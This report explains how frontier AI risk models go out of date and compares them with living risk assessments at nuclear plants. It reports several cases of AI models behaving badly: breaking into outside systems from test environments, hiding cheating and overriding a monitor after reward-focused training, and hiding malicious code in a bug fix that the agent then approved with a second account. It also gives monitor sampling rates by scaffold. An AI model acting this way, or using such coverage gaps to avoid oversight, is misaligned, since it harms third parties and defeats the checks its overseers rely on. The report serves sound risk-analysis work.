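# Keeping frontier AI risk models current as models, tools and safeguards change

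## What a risk model is and why it goes out of date

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day and the software that lets them act on the world. Their developers publish assessments of how likely these systems are to cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging safety research. Each assessment is based on a risk model, which is a structured account of how a harm could happen, with a probability or a rating for each step and for the whole. Nuclear engineers have built numerical risk models of power plants since the 1970s, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

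A risk model describes a system as it stood on one date. Nuclear reactors change slowly enough that their operators can keep revising the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to match the plant, a practice the industry calls living PRA. AI developers change models, tools and safeguards every few weeks, and it is an open question whether anyone can keep a risk model current at that pace.

### From initiating event to end state

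The account starts with an initiating event. In a reactor this might be a burst pipe; for an AI system it might be an attempt by the model to do something its developer has forbidden. Between that event and serious harm stand barriers, each of which may hold or fail. If every barrier on the path fails, the sequence reaches its end state, the harm itself. Multiplication gives the frequency:

frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails, given that the first has failed) × …

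In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, also multiply by the size of the harm. This gives a result in a unit such as dollars of damage per year. The frequency also needs a unit of exposure, meaning the amount of operation over which events are counted. Aviation uses flight hours. The US rule that the paper cites requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

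Here is an example with invented numbers. A company runs AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents attempt a forbidden action 2 times per million agent-hours. Containment, the software boundary around the agent, fails in 5% of those attempts. Live monitoring misses 10% of the escapes. Staff may still discover a missed escape some other way, but they respond too late to 20% of missed escapes. Multiplying these figures gives 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 serious events per million agent-hours. At 50 million agent-hours a year, the company would expect 100 attempts, 5 escapes, 0.5 missed escapes and 0.1 serious events a year, or one serious event every ten years on average.

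An event tree is a diagram of this calculation. It starts from the initiating event and forks at each barrier, with one branch for "holds" and one for "fails", so that every possible outcome is at the end of a path. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the containment failure in the example, the causes might be a misconfigured sandbox (0.03) or a software flaw that the agent exploits (0.02). If the two are independent and either is enough to cause the failure, the chance of failure is 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.02, or about 0.05. Risk analysts commonly use both, calculating the probabilities at the event tree's forks with fault trees.

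The words "given that" in the formula matter because an agent skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be good at fooling a monitor. If monitoring misses half of real escapes, instead of the tenth measured on easier test cases, the yearly figure rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying separately measured probabilities, as if the barriers were independent, will usually underestimate the risk.

Now suppose the product sells well and its use doubles. In the same year, an engineer gives the agents a new tool, and containment fails twice as often as before.

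| | As modelled | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours a year | 50 million | 100 million |
| Forbidden attempts per million agent-hours | 2 | 2 |
| Containment fails | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Monitoring misses the escape | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Response comes too late | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Serious events per million agent-hours | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Serious events a year | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The true rate is now 0.4 serious events a year, or one every two and a half years, but the document still lists 0.1 because nobody has updated the model. The company is unlikely to notice the error from experience soon. If serious events occur independently, the probability of a year without one is about 90% at the old rate and 67% at the new one, so the company should expect a quiet year either way.

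### What AI risk models look like now

Most published AI risk models are less numerical than this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues periodic risk reports, which cover the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation misuses that access. The February *Risk Report* (2026) discussed this danger under the heading of sabotage, using claims about what to expect from earlier models and about the results of alignment tests. The August *Risk Report* (2026) put the argument in a form much closer to the product above.

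The new version starts from a definition. As the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets it out, a computation inside a model is misaligned if two things hold. A reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave), and it influences the output or plausibly could. Anthropic then splits the expected catastrophic harm by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that there is already reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, showing up over a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For the unknown kinds Anthropic counts only severe cases, those that could feed one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future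 models or a model copying itself out of the company's control. Each type contributes one product, and the total is their sum:

harm from one type = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

Most of the entries are words. The ratings below come from the headings of Anthropic's numbered claims.

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence | Expected harm | Mitigation |
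|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Exists, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No claim of its own | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | No claim of its own | Low | Likely |

To address what the sum leaves out, Anthropic also claims that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It further claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to scheme without leaving traces that monitoring would catch. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that if this last claim is false, many of the others fail too. This is the dependence problem from the invented example on a larger scale, since one wrong input would raise several terms together.

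thezvi calls the decomposition an "accounting identity", true but of doubtful use unless someone can measure the parts. A sharper complaint concerns the mitigation of unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, and a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it failed to detect. This seems right as a point about conditional probability: the last factor has to describe a world in which the earlier tests were fooled. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" is weaker than the "likely" it gives the other two types, which concedes part of the point. The term stays small anyway because Anthropic rates the occurrence "very unlikely", so most of the weight falls on that one judgement.

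Verbal ratings make a risk model hard to keep current. Nobody can multiply "low" by "somewhat likely", and if use of the models doubles, nothing in the table shows whether "low" should change. In a related argument for numbers, Murray and colleagues say that a forecast that damage will rise tenfold can be checked against later records, whereas a forecast that it will rise "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong. They acknowledge that there is little data on harm traceable to AI, so the numbers have to come largely from expert judgement.

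In their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine numerical models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage of an attack, such as gaining access or moving through a network, given success at the stage before.

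The team first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities). Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed them in a workshop and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model playing five different experts. A simulation drew thousands of values from the ranges to produce a spread of annual losses in dollars. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the expected loss.

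The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Where the team could compare human experts with simulated ones, their probability estimates were close, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. Estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. But because the experts answered for several levels of benchmark performance, an analyst can update the estimates with a new AI model's score without consulting them again. This avoids repeating a process that takes weeks or months and required 50 estimates from each expert for the one ransomware scenario.

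Murray and colleagues' risk models fix the "state of the art" at the level of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and the best system on BountyBench completed 12.5%. Once AI models can complete every task in both benchmarks, the risk models can't reflect further progress. The risk models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, so a developer could strengthen or switch off its misuse filters without changing any of their numbers.

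### Three ways of going out of date

The first is a change in the system. When a developer releases a new model, retrains an existing one, connects an agent to new tools or alters a safeguard, some probability in the risk model no longer describes any running system. Even one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may need more than one estimate. In June, for example, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model. These changes are the easiest to catch, at least in principle, because the developer makes them and can record them.

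The world around the system can also change, as with the doubled use in the invented example or new habits among attackers and defenders. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' files but increasingly only steals them. A model that multiplies through the encryption stage then describes a kind of attack the group has largely abandoned. Ransom payments and recovery costs also vary widely from year to year, and the team expects to have to update its models constantly and retire some of them. None of these changes would appear in a log of engineering changes. A developer can count its own agent-hours, but it depends on outside data about criminals' behaviour, which may be years old.

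Finally, a risk model can go out of date when people learn something new about a system that hasn't changed. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The disclosure covered events up to 15 July 2026, so the gap had probably opened by August 2025, well before the February report. An outside analyst who had counted those filters as a working barrier on all traffic would have had the wrong risk estimate the whole time.

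A second case concerns tests of hacking ability. A misconfiguration had left some of Anthropic's test environments connected to the open internet, and Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them, dating from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did not know about the January break-in when the February report came out. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. New evidence like this can support an existing risk estimate as well as raise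 it, but the result is only as reliable as the search method, and the first search had missed an incident.

Sometimes the evidence behind a risk model is limited from the start. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly based on information from Anthropic. A probability that depends on what a model cannot do is therefore uncertain too, and may need revising as soon as someone writes harder tasks.

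### The pace of change in 2026

Anthropic's models show how quickly AI systems change. On 7 April 2026, the company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, six months after the SaferAI team had fixed its "state of the art". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first language model able to find severe software vulnerabilities automatically in large numbers. METR published its tests of Mythos 5 on 9 June. By 15 July, Anthropic had a still more capable system called Model 2, which was unreleased but, according to SiliconANGLE, "heavily used" by its staff.

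Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. In the August report, which covered Model 2, it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Soon afterwards it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. The outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October, fourteen weeks after the date the report describes. A month later, METR researchers found that the public models they had tested on skills relevant to AI research were improving fast, and that the improvement was getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

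## How nuclear plants keep their risk models current

Like a frontier AI system, a nuclear plant changes after engineers finish its risk model, called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), though over years instead of weeks. Staff replace valves, add backup generators and rewrite emergency procedures, and any of these changes can make a number in the PRA wrong.

### What makes a PRA a living one

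The usual definition of a living PRA comes from *Living probabilistic safety assessment (LPSA)* (1999), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency calls a PRA a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), as many countries do. Under this definition, analysts update the PRA as necessary to reflect the plant's current design and operation, and they document it so that a reader can trace every part of the model to plant information or a stated assumption. The documentation makes updating practical. When engineers replace a pump, an analyst has to find every failure probability and operator action that depended on the old one, which is slow work in a model without references.

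The agency also wants analysts to revise the model when they learn something new about an unchanged plant, for example from new failure data or research on how an accident would unfold.

Many older probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) were one-off studies that plants produced to show a regulator how safe they were in general. Analysts had to simplify their models because computers were slow, and some early models left out common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several backup components together. The IAEA considers such studies useful for some insights but unsuitable for planning maintenance or judging design changes.

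A risk model can have the right total and still mislead the people who use it. Some reactors have three cooling loops, each with a steam generator whose tubes may rupture. To save effort, modellers commonly assigned every rupture to one generator. The overall frequency of ruptures is then correct, but that generator appears three times as likely to fail as it really is, and the other two appear never to fail. This does little harm in a study of the plant's overall safety, but it distorts the rankings of equipment by importance that maintenance planners need.

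### Risk monitors

People also confuse the living PRA with the risk monitor, which is software that recalculates risk from the equipment in service at a given moment. *Configuration Risk Management*, an Electric Power Research Institute tutorial (Weglian, 2026), explains how the software works. It links each component that staff might remove from service to a basic event, an entry at the bottom of a fault tree such as "pump A fails to start". When staff remove the pump for repair, the software treats that failure as certain and recalculates the whole model. It can also change the frequency of an initiating event, for instance when a storm makes a power cut more likely.

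The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that melt a significant amount of fuel. Monitors compare it with a baseline, the frequency when nothing is out of service, and add up the extra risk over time:

added probability of core damage = (current frequency − baseline frequency) × time in that state

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is 1 in 100,000 per year and that it rises to 5 in 100,000 while a diesel generator is under repair. A seven-day repair adds 0.00004 × 7/365, or about 0.8 in a million. Some US plants have permission to calculate their own repair deadlines this way. Their staff must take precautions once the added probability reaches 1 in a million, which happens here after about nine days. They must finish the repair before the added probability reaches 10 in a million. In this example it would reach that level after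 91 days, but a fixed limit of 30 days applies first.

Plants can also set alarm levels as multiples of the baseline. Weglian gives a scheme in which yellow begins at 2 times the baseline, orange at 10 and red at 20, and points out that making a plant safer can raise its alarm level. The diesel repair, at five times the baseline, is yellow. If safety improvements elsewhere cut the baseline to 0.4 in 100,000 and the missing generator still adds 4 in 100,000, the ratio becomes 11 and the same repair turns orange, even though the plant is now safer with or without the generator. Many US plants are moving to cumulative measures, which don't have this problem.

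The monitor gets its fault trees and failure rates from the living PRA, so any mistakes in them carry over. The IAEA therefore distinguishes reconfiguring a monitor, which staff may do every day as equipment goes in and out of service, from updating it, which means revising the underlying model and data. A monitor can have an up-to-the-minute record of which pumps are available but still use failure rates that are years out of date. The *Review on the Application of Living PSA in Nuclear Power* (2024) repeats the IAEA's definition but then mixes living PSA with risk monitors, listing real-time data updates as a feature of living PSA and treating successive kinds of monitor as stages in its development.

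### From a plant change to a new model of record

Configuration control is the process of recording changes and making sure the PRA reflects them. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff outside the PRA group make most changes to a plant, so plant procedures must ensure that they report new hardware and revised operating instructions to the PRA analysts. The analysts also record their own reasons to update the model, such as new failure data or a real event that it represents badly.

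An analyst then screens each change against the model's assumptions and data, and logs it. The IAEA allows three outcomes. If the change doesn't affect the PRA, the analyst does nothing more. If the effect can wait, the analyst holds the change for the next update. If it can't wait, the analyst schedules an update straight away.

The log has to include small changes because they can add up. If a plant makes ten modifications in two years and each raises the core damage frequency by 3%, an analyst might reasonably put off updating the model for any one of them. Together, though, they raise the frequency by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). Under the IAEA's procedure, analysts keep such changes on record until there are enough of them to warrant an update.

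To incorporate a change, analysts identify the parts of the model it affects and do any supporting calculations, such as how quickly the core would heat up. They revise the fault trees and data, recalculate the results and have the work reviewed. Then they update the files that explain each part of the model, archive the old version and tell the people who rely on the results.

In the United States, the approved version of a plant's risk model is called the model of record. Analysts may also keep a working model with newer changes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection guidance in *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) allows for recent changes that are not yet in the model of record. Even a well-run plant therefore has an official risk model that is somewhat out of date, along with a list of the known differences.

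This lag is deliberate. The IAEA considers continuous updating impracticable because of the labour involved and the difficulty of controlling so many versions. It recommends assessing every change within a year. It also suggests that the plant audit the process and formally amend the PRA every three years, even if nothing urgent comes up.

Upkeep takes a lot of work. The agency estimates that building a Level 1 PRA, which covers accidents at full power up to core damage, takes 96 to 200 person-months. It describes an in-house upkeep team of perhaps four to seven experts, who would work 48 to 84 person-months a year. Within about four years at most, such a team would work as many person-months as it took to build the original model, though it would spend some of that time using the PRA.

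### Borssele's living PRA

The Dutch plant at Borssele has had a full living PRA since 1995. *A Plant's Perspective on a Full Scope PSA Update* (Roose, Schoonakker and colleagues, 2014) describes the PRA's first two decades from the point of view of the plant's staff and their consultants. Work started in 1989, and the first version, finished in 1992, covered only internal faults at full power. By 1995 the PRA also covered shutdown, fires and floods (though not earthquakes), and it included all three levels of analysis: core damage, the release of radioactive material, and harm to people nearby. The plant added a risk monitor in 1998.

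Anyone at the plant who notices a mismatch between the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and reality can enter a note in a database, and the PRA staff work from those notes. Most updates are minor. A major update is done when the results change significantly or a licence application needs it, and it includes completely rewriting the documented results.

In 2009 the Dutch regulator asked the IAEA to review the plant's PRA, partly because the Level 2 model of radioactive releases was about 15 years old. Nine experts reviewed the PRA for two weeks in September 2010 and raised 134 issues. Of these, 29 did not apply, three were of high importance and 49 were of medium importance. The reviewers concluded that the PRA was suitable for its uses, but the regulator required the plant to resolve every recommendation.

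| Part of the PRA | Before the review | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause failures | Modelled for important systems only | More than 2,000 events |
| Operator actions studied in detail | The 25 most important as of 2006 | Almost 200 |
| Radioactive releases | Little changed since the early 1990s | New plant-specific model, 49 accident calculations |
| Flooding from the estuary | Earlier estimates | Significantly lower probability |

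These revisions mostly addressed outdated methods rather than new equipment, since the PRA already included the plant's large modifications of 1997 and 2006. The original analysts had limited the common-cause modelling because their software would have taken too long to solve a fuller version. Changes to other parts of the model after 2006 had also altered which 25 operator actions mattered most, so some important ones had no detailed analysis.

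The overhaul took several person-years and involved three consultancies. When seven of the reviewers returned in April 2013, they found that the high-importance issues had been resolved. They counted 32 issues, old and new, none above medium importance. But the risk monitor still used the older model, so the staff who scheduled maintenance had not yet benefited from the new one.

Roose and colleagues also warn that a PRA tends to become more pessimistic with each major update. For example, the new method for operator actions did not count repairs to failed equipment. The team put a repair back into one scenario after confirming that spare parts were available and interviewing maintenance staff. Exaggerating a risk in one place can draw attention away from a real one elsewhere. Operators at Borssele generally accept the monitor's results unless they are wildly different from what they expected,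 so a moderate error could last a long time.

### Maintenance and upgrades

Borssele's overhaul combined PRA maintenance and PRA upgrades, which US practice separates. Under the PRA standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS), maintenance updates the PRA to match the plant using existing methods, for example by adding a new pump to the model or entering a more recent failure rate. An upgrade introduces a new method or significantly changes the PRA's scope or capability. The NRC endorses the standard, with some exceptions, in Regulatory Guide 1.200.

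Both kinds of change must meet the standard's technical requirements, but only an upgrade needs a new peer review, in which experts check the PRA against the standard. Earlier reviewers have already judged the existing methods and how the team applies them, so entering a new failure rate by a method they accepted doesn't require another review, even if the new rate changes the result a great deal. A new method needs review because they haven't judged it, but the review can be limited to the part of the PRA that changed. Without this distinction, a plant would need outside reviewers every time it replaced a valve, and it would probably update its PRA less often.

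The boundary between maintenance and an upgrade isn't always clear. Borssele's move from one accident-simulation program to another for its Level 2 analysis would clearly be an upgrade. The work on operator actions is harder to classify. The team used a tool called the HRA Calculator to study 25 actions in 2006, and later used it for almost 200. Since the method was the same, a US plant could call this maintenance. But the PRA gained detailed estimates for many more actions, which arguably changes what it can do. The new work also examined dependency, meaning how one operator error makes the next more likely. If the earlier PRA had no comparable analysis, there would be a strong case for calling the work an upgrade and getting a peer review.

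### How often plants must update

In the United States, the deadline depends on the plant's licence and on which optional programmes it has joined.

| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.71(h) | Holders of a combined licence to build and operate a reactor | Upgrade every four years |
| 10 CFR 50.69(e) | Plants that set equipment requirements by importance to risk | Review changes and update as appropriate every two refuelling outages |
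| Risk-informed completion times | Plants that calculate their own repair deadlines | Update every two refuelling cycles |
| IAEA guidance | Any plant with a living PRA | Assess changes within a year; audit and amend every three years |

US reactors usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, so two refueling cycles take three to four years. The eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires each four-year upgrade to cover the initiating events and operating modes in the NRC-endorsed standards that were in effect a year earlier. When the profession agrees on how to model another hazard and these standards include it, the plant has to add it at the next upgrade they apply to.

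The same section of the code has a separate rule for the safety analysis report, the main document describing a plant and its safety case. Operators must revise the report at least every 24 months, and each revision must include all changes up to a coverage date no more than six months before they file it with the regulator.

The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under a May 2025 presidential order. It proposed the broadest set of changes on 1 July 2026. The list of major provisions in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026) includes no change to PRA update intervals, and the four-year rule was still in force on 16 July. In October the NRC issued a final rule on reusing earlier government safety reviews of demonstration reactors. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described it on 28 October as the first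 major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, which implies that the July proposal was not yet final.

The July proposal would, however, give plants a new use for their PRAs. Operators can already make some changes without the NRC's approval if the changes raise the frequency of accidents only minimally. Under the proposal, they could use PRA results to show this if the PRA has appropriate scope and quality and the plant keeps its other safety margins. An outdated PRA could then wrongly support further changes, and operators would need to add each of those to the PRA too.

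### What inspectors check and what they have found

For years, the NRC examined a plant's PRA when approving a programme that depended on it, but had no inspection to confirm that the PRA stayed current afterwards. The NRC acknowledged this gap in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control* (2024) and gave inspectors a set of voluntary checks. In May 2026 the agency added a review of selected parts of the PRA to its regular inspection of maintenance risk. In a September revision, it dropped the recommended fixed number of these reviews and let inspectors decide how many to do.

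Inspectors' main test is to pick some significant past modifications and look for them in the PRA change log and the model of record. They also check whether the plant has evaluated the cumulative effect of its changes and correctly classified each revision as maintenance or an upgrade. Every upgrade should have a peer review. If there is a backlog of old issues, inspectors ask why they remain unresolved and whether they affect the results. They also look at how PRA staff learn of changes, since a required signature is more reliable than a conversation between colleagues.

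The NRC based these checks on eight voluntary plant visits and concluded that the plants were generally maintaining their PRAs well enough for the programmes that used them. Most had a well-defined process for engineering changes. Information from operations, maintenance and the rest of the industry tended to reach analysts informally and depended on their individual skill and contacts. Because the visits were not inspections, the agency recorded the following cases as potential issues, not violations.

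At a site with two reactors, engineers had installed two extra diesel generators. A controller would connect them to the plant only if both were running, but the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) counted one as enough. One would be enough if operators overrode the controller, but the PRA did not include the chance that they would fail to do so.

In another case, plant staff replaced a valve in a backup cooling system with an identical one, and the plant's screening rule exempted like-for-like replacements from PRA review. That exemption was sound only if the PRA modeled the old valve correctly. NRC staff found that the PRA did not include the possibility that the valve would fail to close, which could divert water from where it was needed. In a third case, a modification had connected the drains of rooms that housed separate backup pumps, and the flooding model left out possible failures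 of valves that protect against flooding.

One plant had last updated its failure data in 2016, using its own records from January 2010 to January 2016 and industry-wide figures from a 2010 edition. Staff said they had been busy introducing two new programmes that rely on the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. They had checked that newer data would change the core damage frequency only slightly, but not how it would affect the plant's calculated repair deadlines. Those deadlines depend on how much the frequency rises when a particular component is out of service, and newer data could change that increase substantially even if the baseline frequency barely moves.

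### What the practice depends on

All these routines assume that most of the risk model stays valid after each change. A new pump takes the old one's place in the fault tree, so an analyst can adjust a few entries and recalculate. In Borssele's overhaul, many parts changed together. The tasks affected one another, some had to wait for others, and the project needed full-time coordination. Retraining an AI model may be more like that overhaul than like replacing a pump, because it can change the system's behaviour in many areas at once.

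The analysts also know what the components are and how they fail. A valve can stick open or closed, and a generator can fail to start or can shut down while running. The omissions the NRC found were serious enough to investigate, but they involved ordinary kinds of failure that an engineer could recognise by comparing the drawings with the model.

Changes to a plant are slow and deliberate. Engineers prepare and approve a modification before anyone installs it, and analysts can sometimes calculate its effect on risk in advance. Waiting up to a year to assess a change is tolerable when the equipment will stay in place for decades, but if the equipment lasted only three months, it could be gone before analysts finished the assessment.

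Finally, plants share failure data. If a valve fails once in 1,000 attempts to open it, a plant that tests one such valve every month would see a failure about once in 83 years, which is too seldom to estimate the rate. If the industry has 400 of these valves, the same monthly tests produce 4,800 attempts and about five failures a year. An analyst can then combine the shared data with the plant's own. Suppose the industry has recorded 5 failures in 5,000 attempts and the plant has had 2 in 500. One simple method is to add the two records, which gives 7 failures in 5,500 attempts, or about 0.13%, compared with 0.4% from the plant's record alone. Regulators also learn from individual events through precursor analysis, which estimates how likely a near miss was to have ended in an accident.

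Plants also share data across national borders. Borssele, for example, used common-cause data from the NRC in its overhaul. Sharing data is valid only if the components are similar and do similar work. If the plant's valve had a different design or handled dirtier water, the two failures in 500 might be the better guide, and averaging them with the industry's record would hide a problem.

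## What counts as the configuration of a deployed AI system

Nuclear analysts can work from drawings that show the pumps and valves a risk model has to cover. AI developers have no such drawings, and a model's name is a poor substitute. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Fable 5 has filters that block more kinds of requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, through a programme for securing critical software. A criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack would therefore have different chances of getting it from the two models.

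The configuration of a deployed AI system is everything about it that the risk estimate depends on. It has nine parts, and people outside the developer's risk team can change each of them.

| Part of the configuration | What it changes in the risk model | Who can change it without the risk team knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | What the system can do, and how often it attempts something forbidden | Training staff; for a company that rents the model, the provider |
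| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages) | How often the system attempts or agrees to something harmful | Product teams and customers |
| Scaffold and tools | Whether an attempt succeeds, and which barriers stand in its way | Any employee or customer who builds an agent |
| Inference compute (the computing a model uses to answer) | The chance of success per task | Users, by choosing a setting or trying again |
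| Safeguards | The chance that each barrier fails | Engineers who retune a filter or exempt some traffic from it |
| Access | How many people could misuse the system, and who they are | Sales staff, suppliers, thieves with a stolen key |
| Internal uses | What a misbehaving model could damage inside the company | Any team that gives an agent new permissions |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Skills, refusals and the rate of forbidden attempts | Customers; with open weights, anyone |
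| Scale of use | Exposure, and so the expected number of events a year | Nobody in particular, since it grows as users do more |

Anthropic already keeps a partial inventory in an appendix to its February report, which sorts its models into categories and notes where people can access them, how they use them, what the models can do and what alignment tests found. The appendix does not list the safeguards that run on each access route. Most models that Anthropic or its customers have fine-tuned share a single entry, which describes their capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of the underlying models and their alignment as "not evaluated". Anthropic justifies this by saying that few people use them and that the most capable underlying model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is relatively weak. This is a reasonable way to save effort only while both facts remain true.

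Recording the version is also harder than it sounds. Anthropic reviews a new model's risks before its staff start using it widely. As thezvi points out, the evidence for that review comes mostly or entirely from checkpoints saved earlier in training, so from the first day, the weights in use differ from those reviewed.

### How much the parts can matter

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure these effects. It reviewed ways of improving a trained model, such as giving it tools or a better scaffold, and converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The estimates are for models much weaker than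 today's, but they show why a risk model must cover more than the model's weights.

Inference compute can decide whether a model passes a danger threshold. In February Anthropic gave results for long virology tasks that test whether a model can work through the process of acquiring a pathogen. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, where a success meant that at least one of five attempts passed. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 0.8. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success on one attempt would be:

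1 − (1 − 0.912)^(1/5) ≈ 0.38 for Opus 4.6

1 − (1 − 0.635)^(1/5) ≈ 0.18 for Sonnet 4

On a single attempt, neither model would come near the threshold. With eight attempts instead of five, Sonnet 4 would just reach it (1 − 0.365^(8/5) ≈ 0.80), although Anthropic keeps that model under its lighter safeguards. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a model may make the same mistake every time, so eight attempts would probably help less than this. Anthropic also relied on several other tests. Still, because a user can always try again, a threshold of 0.8 means little unless the risk model also states how many attempts it allows.

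More compute doesn't always help. The blogger Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican on a bicycle at each of its five reasoning levels, which control how long the model thinks. The second-highest level produced the best drawing. At the highest, the model used 128,000 tokens (word fragments) on thinking and ran out of tokens before it drew anything. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had not failed this way at the same level. This was one informal test, but it shows that a setting with the same name can have a different effect in the next version.

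Further training can weaken refusals by accident. While developing the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used a dataset meant to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour. A bug made the model learn the bad behaviour as well, according to the passages thezvi quotes from Anthropic's August report. Afterwards the model was roughly twice as likely as Mythos Preview, at a comparable stage, to continue a harmful reply that someone else had started for it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before the mistake. The comparison is between two different models, so the bug may not account for the whole difference.

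Training can also change how a model reacts to its prompt. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to get the highest score by any means. In tasks with no sign of a score or a grader, the trained model still looked well aligned. When told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor. On a test called ImpossibleCode it cheated a lot, but significantly less when the prompt described the exercise as a test for cheating. That wording had made little difference before the training, so measuring its effect then would not have shown its effect afterwards. The nine parts interact, so testing them one at a time can miss a dangerous combination.

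The choice of scaffold affects the barriers as well as the model's skill. One of Anthropic's internal monitors, which examines both prompts and replies, samples 25% of the potentially impactful actions that agents take through the most common coding scaffolds. It samples 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the monitor samples each action separately, an agent that takes ten such actions has a 94% chance of having at least one examined on a common scaffold, and a 2% chance on an unusual one. Another monitor, which reads only replies, narrows the gap. It covers all replies with extended thinking from common scaffolds, and 5% of such replies elsewhere if they involve tools. An engineer who moves an agent to a custom scaffold may not realise that this changes how it is monitored.

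A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute shows what models can do when several parts of the configuration change together. The institute removed the usual safeguards, gave the models internet access and ran one hacking challenge 122 times. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models took 19 actions against real targets across ten of these runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve it. These figures don't measure how much the safeguards help, because the report's description of the test includes no matching runs with safeguards on. Ten in 122 is also not the rate for Mythos 5, because the runs involved several models.

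### The contractor filter gap

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are classifiers, models that read requests and replies as they happen and block the dangerous ones. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations.

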